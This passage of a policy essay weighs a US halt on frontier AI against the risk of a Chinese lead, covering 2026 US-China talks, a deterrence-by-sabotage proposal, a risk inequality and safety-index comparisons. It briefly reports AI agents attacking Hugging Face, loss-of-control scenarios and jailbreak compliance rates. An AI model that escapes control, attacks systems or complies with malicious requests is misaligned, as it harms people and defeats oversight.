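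Somebody also has to decide whether the condition has been met, and a president who opposed any halt could keep finding faults in the Chinese offer. Developers might also rush to finish large training runs before the starting date. A conditional law is still a clearer offer than a company executive's statement that he would stop if everyone else did, because it specifies what Beijing would have to do.

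#### Deterrence without a treaty

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose mutual assured AI malfunction, a way to restrain rivals that have not agreed to stop. If one country seemed close to an AI system that would let it dominate the others, its rivals would sabotage the project, starting with spying and cyberattacks and bombing data centres if necessary. The threat of sabotage is meant to deter any country from trying. CAIS, the research group that Hendrycks founded, summarises the strategy as deterrence, competitiveness and nonproliferation, which includes compulsory location checks on advanced chips.

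Deterrence doesn't require inspectors or trust. It also addresses the fear of being overtaken, since the United States could halt its own research and still threaten to disable a Chinese project that went too far. But China could make the same threat against American companies, which are closer to the frontier and so would be the first targets.

A country needs good intelligence to know that a rival's project is close to success, and it may be hard to tell a dangerous training run from an ordinary one. If AI research speeds up sharply, the warning could come too late. A developer with copies of its model in several places could also recover from an attack. During the Cold War each side knew roughly what would start a nuclear war, but no government has said which AI project it would attack.

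Katzke and Futerman treat the danger of such an attack as a reason not to race, while Hendrycks and his co-authors want to use it to create stability. Both could be right for a time. But a misjudged cyberattack on a data centre could start the war that deterrence was meant to prevent, so deterrence would be a poor substitute for an agreement both sides could check.

### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

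#### The September summit

President Xi visited Washington in September 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the first round of AI talks. The two governments then announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and promised a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which are nearly identical, though the American one calls AI "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for it.

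Neither text limits what anyone may build. Berkowitz notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to report. A channel like this could still prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, for example if AI agents from one country attacked computers in the other without orders. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports no major breakthroughs at the summit, though analysts valued the new working groups.

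On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That would be a useful start on verification, because inspectors from both countries would need to agree on how to measure a model's abilities.

#### The Shenzhen meeting

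Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Trump told the summit that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on preventing AI security risks and to keep the technology under human control. According to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), the Chinese foreign ministry said Trump also called for cooperation, but its account describes no specific safety mechanism.

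The best-known result of the talks is one Bessent described in a television interview on 20 November, when he said the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement after the talks included this.

Bessent also described the understanding in two ways. He said that humans would be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, but also that no major military operation would begin without a human. The second version would leave AI free to make many smaller decisions. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

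Trump went further than Bessent, speaking of "joint guardrails" and saying that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", as Frudd (2026) reports in *Bessent*. The White House did not answer a request for details. These remarks are hard to reconcile with Trump's speech in Shenzhen, unless he objects only to rules written by international bodies and would accept rules the two governments wrote themselves.

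| Subject | What the governments put in writing | What American officials said |
|---|---|---|
| Regular talks | A dialogue on risks and benefits | It should include methods for testing models |
| Incidents | A communication channel | Each side would alert the other to serious incidents |
| Military decisions | Nothing after the Shenzhen talks | Humans would always be involved |
| Safety rules | No specific mechanism in the Chinese account | "Joint guardrails" and "moderate regulations" |
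| Frontier training | No limits | The United States must stay ahead |

The understanding on military decisions would not slow frontier research even if both armies obeyed it. A company could train a far more capable model and sell it to civilians, or to an army that kept a human in charge. Bessent said the understanding had nothing to do with competition. In the same interview, he called Chinese models dangerous and said American laboratories had to stay at the frontier to defend against them, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

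#### The next round

The two governments scheduled another round of the dialogue for 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026), a report in Taiwan's United Daily News. Neither government seems to have published an account of it by early December. The presidents may meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, which would be their fourth meeting of the year.

Abiri (2026), in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, a commentary for the Chinese outlet Caixin, proposes that the US-China dialogue on AI should next cover what developers must do before they release a system. IFP wants the American government to use the dialogue to draw up joint guidelines on rapid AI progress and prepare ways to verify them. The Chinese experts in Hong Kong who rejected a slowdown also favoured working with the United States on safety, according to DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma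 çağrısına karşı çıktı*.

Joint work on testing and verification would therefore meet the least resistance. Neither government would have to give up a training run, and engineers from both countries could find out whether the power meters and network taps work on each other's chips. Beijing and Washington would also learn how much access each is prepared to give, before either has to risk its position in AI by relying on that access.

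## Is an authoritarian lead worse than the danger a halt would reduce?

Whether an authoritarian lead is worse than the danger a halt would reduce depends mostly on how long the lead would last. A Chinese lead of a year or two would probably do much less harm than a loss of control over AI, but a permanent one might be nearly as bad. A country that halts alone also gains less safety than it might expect, because its rival could still cause the catastrophe the halt was meant to prevent.

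### What an authoritarian state could gain

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) is the fullest recent statement of the fear of an authoritarian lead. It describes two possible worlds. In one, the United States has tightened its chip controls and curbed distillation, so its models are 12 to 24 months ahead of China's. In the other, Chinese models are only a few months behind, and the Chinese government has put them to use faster than democracies have.

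Anthropic warns in its introduction of China overtaking America, but in its detailed version of the bad scenario the United States is still slightly ahead. That lead is about the same as most estimates of the current one, so Anthropic is mainly arguing for widening the lead. Either a halt or carrying on as now could bring about the world it fears.

The first danger of an authoritarian lead is repression. Dictators have always needed people to carry out surveillance and arrests, and those people sometimes refuse. AI could do much of this work instead. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei imagines a system that reads the world's electronic communications and lists everyone who disagrees with the government, even people who never said so openly. Armed drones could follow every citizen, and AI companions could use years of knowledge about someone to shape that person's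 opinions. Anthropic points to Xinjiang, where Chinese security agencies already combine facial recognition, biometric data and monitoring of communications.

A leading state could also gain power over other countries. According to Anthropic, the Chinese army already buys commercial AI, including DeepSeek models that coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. Better models could speed up research on chips, biotechnology and materials, which would strengthen the army further. Cheap Chinese models and data centres could give Beijing influence over technical standards and over poorer countries that rely on them for AI.

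In Amodei's worst case, these gains could combine to produce a worldwide dictatorship. If each generation of AI helps to build the next, the leading country might get too far ahead for anyone to catch up. Amodei doubts that nuclear weapons would reliably protect other countries, because a powerful AI might find submarines or disable the satellites that detect launches.

### How much depends on being first?

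Repression at home is the harm that depends least on leading in AI. A government needs good enough models and chips to run them on, but not the best models. Amodei thinks AI-enabled totalitarianism may be the default outcome within China. He adds that several powers could each repress their own people even if none could defeat the others. Much of this harm would therefore occur whether or not the United States halted. A halt might even delay it slightly by leaving Chinese developers with less to copy.

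*AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination* objects that authoritarian rule is an internal matter and doesn't make a state a threat to others. A state's form of government is indeed weak evidence about its foreign policy. But Anthropic also accuses Beijing of causing harm abroad by hacking foreign companies and governments and selling surveillance technology to other autocrats.

Being first matters most in hacking. With early access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. If a Chinese company had built such a model first, the Chinese government might have found those bugs before they were fixed. It could do serious damage with a lead of a few months, but its advantage would shrink as defenders got similar models and repaired their software.

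Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, questions even this example in ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. He says it is unclear whether Chinese law would make an AI laboratory report such discoveries to the government first. He also reads Mozilla's account of its work with Mythos as evidence that many of its systems were already fairly secure.

Ding and Anthropic disagree more sharply about how quickly armies can adopt new technology. Anthropic expects a government to field a new military capability within weeks. Ding, who has studied more than ten general-purpose technologies, expects it to take far longer. He points out that electricity changed armies over decades, mostly through communications, transport and logistics rather than spectacular weapons. He also cites three OpenAI engineers who built a product entirely from AI-written code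 and for a time spent every Friday cleaning up bad code, and a whole army would have much more to reorganise.

A reader of Ding's newsletter replied that he too readily dismissed the possibility that AI would improve massively in a short time. The criticism is fair, especially since Ding wrote in May, before the acceleration that Amodei described in September. AI might also help an army reorganise, but someone would still have to manufacture the drones, test them and persuade commanders to rely on them.

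Influence over standards depends more on wide use than on having the best model. The Chinese government is already pursuing wide use, and the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) leaves open whether Beijing prefers this strategy or adopted it because chips are scarce. Under a halt, American companies would lose this influence only gradually, as the models they could still sell grew older.

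Wide use of Chinese technology may not spread Chinese politics either. ChinAI quotes two scholars of internet governance, Christopher Yoo and Alex Mueller, who point out that the internet did not make China, Russia or Iran free. They see no more reason to expect Chinese-style internet infrastructure to make free governments repressive. Customers can also alter open-weight models. The American company Perplexity once offered a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had retrained to remove the censorship.

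Only the lasting advantage depends entirely on being first, and the evidence for such an advantage is weak. Anthropic itself warns that the word "race" wrongly suggests a finish line. The United States has led since at least 2023, and its lead has not become too large to close, although AI did little of the research for most of that time. If China overtook the United States during a halt, it would still have far fewer chips, and the United States could start training again. The danger is greatest if China develops self-improving AI before US training resumes.

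In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees with Amodei that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but he thinks the danger of a Chinese lead has been asserted more than demonstrated. He asks how a small advantage in models would become military domination when energy, factories, alliances and logistics also matter. He also asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control AI if it became powerful enough to make all of those irrelevant.

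### If nobody can control it

People who think the builder's nationality hardly matters start from Bauschard's last question. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which drafted the treaty to ban large-scale training, takes that position. On this view, a dictator can use AI to stay in power only if it obeys him. If it doesn't, he loses control along with everyone else, and his political system makes little difference to the result.

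People can hold this view without thinking well of the Chinese government. They could agree with Amodei about how dangerous a dictator with obedient superintelligence would be, but consider that outcome unlikely because they don't expect superintelligence to obey anyone. Amodei thinks an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the risk. The two sides disagree mostly about how hard AI is to control.

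A halt might make it harder to find out how dangerous AI is. A forum commenter responding to *On the Adolescence of Technology*, a review of Amodei's January essay, asks how Amodei could obtain evidence that would cause China to stop. The commenter cites *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a mostly obedient model comes before the dangerous ones, so researchers have nothing alarming to find until a more advanced model exists. If AI developed that way, a country that stopped early might never find the evidence it needed to persuade its rival. But the incidents of summer 2026 suggest that today's models already misbehave enough to be worth studying.

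### Threats to democracy at home

The comparison also depends on what an American lead would be like. Amodei ranks the Chinese Communist Party as the greatest danger, but puts democracies with advanced AI second. Undemocratic countries with large data centres are third, and AI companies, including his own, are fourth. Democracies rely on soldiers and officials who may refuse an illegal order, and AI lets a handful of people do without them.

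The law may not be enough to prevent abuse. Amodei suggests the American government could probably record every conversation in public places without breaking the constitution. Before AI, nobody could have listened to all the recordings, but AI could transcribe them and infer the loyalties of most citizens. He wants to arm democracies against autocracies, but with an absolute ban on using AI for mass surveillance or propaganda at home.

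It is hard for democracies to use AI to counter authoritarian states while also preventing its abuse at home. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* reports that Anthropic had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million and supplied Claude to classified networks through Palantir. American immigration officers use Palantir's software to track down migrants. The article concludes that Anthropic's products could strengthen autocracy at home.

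Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that Anthropic refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its model, because of concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and lost the contract. This shows that a company can act as a check on its government, though a fragile one, since the government can buy from a competitor. The index also reports that when an interviewer asked Amodei about his company's possible role in an American strike that reportedly killed around 120 children, he said he did not know how the military had used the system.

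Companies could also concentrate power. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Sam Altman has named two major risks from AI: loss of control, and excessive power in the hands of one person or company. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) believes that Amodei is sincere but objects to letting the industry supervise itself. He expects outside evaluators without government backing to end up like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to police Enron. A legal halt would limit companies more firmly than their own promises would, but the government would keep whatever models it already had.

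Even so, the American and Chinese governments are not equivalent, because Americans can still vote out their leaders, sue them and criticise them in the press. But the harm of a Chinese lead is how much worse a future led by China would be than one led by the United States. The more likely AI is to weaken American democracy, the smaller that harm.

### The comparison as an inequality

A halt is better than carrying on if:

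**C > A × h + D**

- **C** is the fall in the probability of catastrophe.
- **A** is the rise in the probability of an authoritarian lead.
- **h** is the harm of that lead as a share of the harm of a catastrophe.
- **D** is the cost of delaying AI's benefits, measured on the same scale.

Suppose a halt lowers the probability of catastrophe from 10% to 7% and raises the probability of an authoritarian lead from 10% to 30%, and that the delay itself has no downside. These numbers are illustrative, not estimates. C is then 0.03 and A is 0.20, so the halt is better only if h is below 0.03 ÷ 0.20, or 0.15, meaning that the lead is less than 15% as bad as the catastrophe.

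Whether an authoritarian lead is worse than the danger a halt would reduce depends largely on how long the lead lasts. Suppose a permanent Chinese lead would be half as bad as a catastrophe and a temporary one 2% as bad. If a lead had a one-in-ten chance of becoming permanent, h would be about 7% and the halt would pass. If the chance were one in three, h would be about 18% and the halt would fail. Two people could therefore agree about how bad each kind of lead would be and still disagree about the halt, because one of them thinks a lead is more likely to become permanent.

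A halt would do harm by delaying AI's benefits. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. About 60 million people die each year, about 0.75% of everyone alive. Even if a year's delay caused all those deaths, D would be only 0.0075 on a scale where 1 is human extinction, and the limit on h would fall from 15% to about 11%. This estimate leaves out suffering and poverty, but it also assumes that AI could prevent every death at once. If catastrophe means something milder than extinction, delay counts for more.

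Milder restrictions are easier to justify than a halt. Astral Codex Ten estimates that the proposed safety rules short of a pause would affect the race with China by perhaps 1–2%. If a rule raised the probability of a Chinese lead by two percentage points and lowered the probability of catastrophe by three, it would be worth having even if the lead were as bad as the catastrophe.

### When the rival carries on

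A halt in one country directly reduces only that country's share of the danger. Suppose someone is certain to build superintelligence, and the only question is who does it first. Without a halt, the United States has a 90% chance of being first and, if it is, a 10% risk of causing a catastrophe. A halt lowers its chance of being first to 70%, but the country uses the time to halve its risk to 5%. China's risk is the same in both cases. The table shows how the result changes depending on how careful China is, again with illustrative numbers.

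| China's risk if it is first | Total risk without a halt | Total risk with a halt | The halt is better if the lead is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.5% | 5% | Less than 22.5% as bad as catastrophe |
| 10% | 10% | 6.5% | Less than 17.5% as bad |
| 20% | 11% | 9.5% | Less than 7.5% as bad |
| 30% | 12% | 12.5% | Never |

Without a rival, the halt would cut the risk of catastrophe by five percentage points. With a rival whose risk is 10%, it would cut the risk by 3.5 points. If China were three times as dangerous as the United States had been before the halt, the halt would make a catastrophe more likely. If the halt lasted so long that China was certain to be first, and China's risk was 10%, the total risk would be 10% with or without the halt.

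China's risk might fall during an American halt, because its developers would have less reason to hurry. But the halt could end with the two countries level. Anthropic expects a close race to push companies on both sides to release models sooner and with less testing, and to make governments reluctant to regulate. The United States could then lose some of the safety it had gained from the halt.

In ChinAI, Ding doubts that a large American lead is safer. He cites the finding by Armstrong and colleagues that extra teams can sometimes reduce the risk, but that finding is not about the size of the lead. He makes a stronger argument when he warns that tighter chip controls, which Anthropic wants in order to extend the lead, would make it harder to cooperate with China on safety.

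The same arithmetic applies to people who think almost nobody could control superintelligence. Suppose the risk of losing control is 90% whoever builds it. Raising China's chance of being first from 10% to 30% then adds only two percentage points to the chance of a dictator with an obedient superintelligence, because China would lose control nine times out of ten. Even if such a dictator were as bad as the catastrophe of losing control, a halt would be worth it if it cut the total risk of that catastrophe by more than two points. But these people seldom expect a short halt in one country to achieve that much, since the rival's project would be just as deadly. This helps explain why, as Astral Codex Ten notes, most people who want a complete pause want a mutual one.

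### Are Chinese developers less careful?

The published evidence mostly favours American developers, but even the best of them do not score well. The Future of Life Institute asked seven experts to grade nine companies on evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026. The overall score runs from 0 to 4.3. The last column covers plans and research for keeping very powerful AI under control.

| Company | Home | Overall grade | Score | Existential safety |
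|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | C+ | 2.66 | D+ |
| OpenAI | United States | C | 2.28 | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | Britain, American-owned | C | 2.01 | D |
| Meta | United States | D+ | 1.32 | F |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | China | D− | 0.88 | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | D− | 0.87 | F |
| xAI | United States | F | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | China | F | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | France | F | 0.33 | F |

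The five American-owned companies average about 1.8 on the index, and the three Chinese ones about 0.7. But xAI, one of the American companies, scored below Zhipu and Alibaba, so an American winner would not necessarily be careful. The index depends heavily on what companies disclose, and DeepSeek and Alibaba did not answer its survey. None of the Chinese companies had published a full safety framework. The reviewers thought the Chinese companies' grades owed more to Chinese regulation than to the companies' own efforts.

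American safety standards are also falling. According to the index, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have joined Anthropic in weakening or dropping their promises to pause, even if competitors did not, if their models approached certain danger limits.

Tests of whether models refuse dangerous requests give mixed results. Anthropic cites an American government test in which DeepSeek's R1-0528, a 2025 model, complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get around its safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. Anthropic also notes that only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety results as of 2025, and that users can remove the safeguards from open-weight models. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the comparison, but the 94% figure comes from the government test.

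Chinese models differ widely in how well they resist attempts to get around their safeguards. In tests by the company Holistic AI, reported in TechRepublic's *The Chinese AI Surge*, MiniMax M2 resisted every attempt, as did Claude 4.5, while Kimi K2 resisted only 42%. MiniMax may have copied some of Claude's caution along with its abilities, since Anthropic accuses it of distilling Claude on a large scale.

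Chinese researchers do study these dangers. The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory assessed about 20 Chinese and Western models for much the same risks that Western researchers look for and reached similar findings, according to the newsletter Import AI. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that CAICT, a Chinese government research institute, has also found high risks in Chinese models but kept most of the results anonymous. Customers and foreign governments therefore cannot tell which companies need to improve.

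Keeping a superintelligence under control is a different problem from getting a model to refuse a request for a weapon, and it matters more for the inequality. We have almost no basis for comparing the two countries on it. The most serious known incident, the attack on Hugging Face in July, involved an American company's agents. But American companies have the most capable agents and disclose more about them, so a similar failure in China might have stayed secret. It is reasonable to suppose that Chinese developers are somewhat less careful today. In the table, though, a halt would increase the risk only if they were three times as likely to lose control, and nobody has shown that they are.

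Chinese safety practice could also improve during a halt. The Carnegie Endowment reported in 2025 that the experts behind CnAISDA, China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes, seemed genuinely worried about catastrophic risks, and that a speech by Xi suggested they might be influencing the leadership. If they persuaded Beijing to require more safety work before its companies trained stronger models, an American halt would reduce the danger more, but there is little sign of such a requirement so far.
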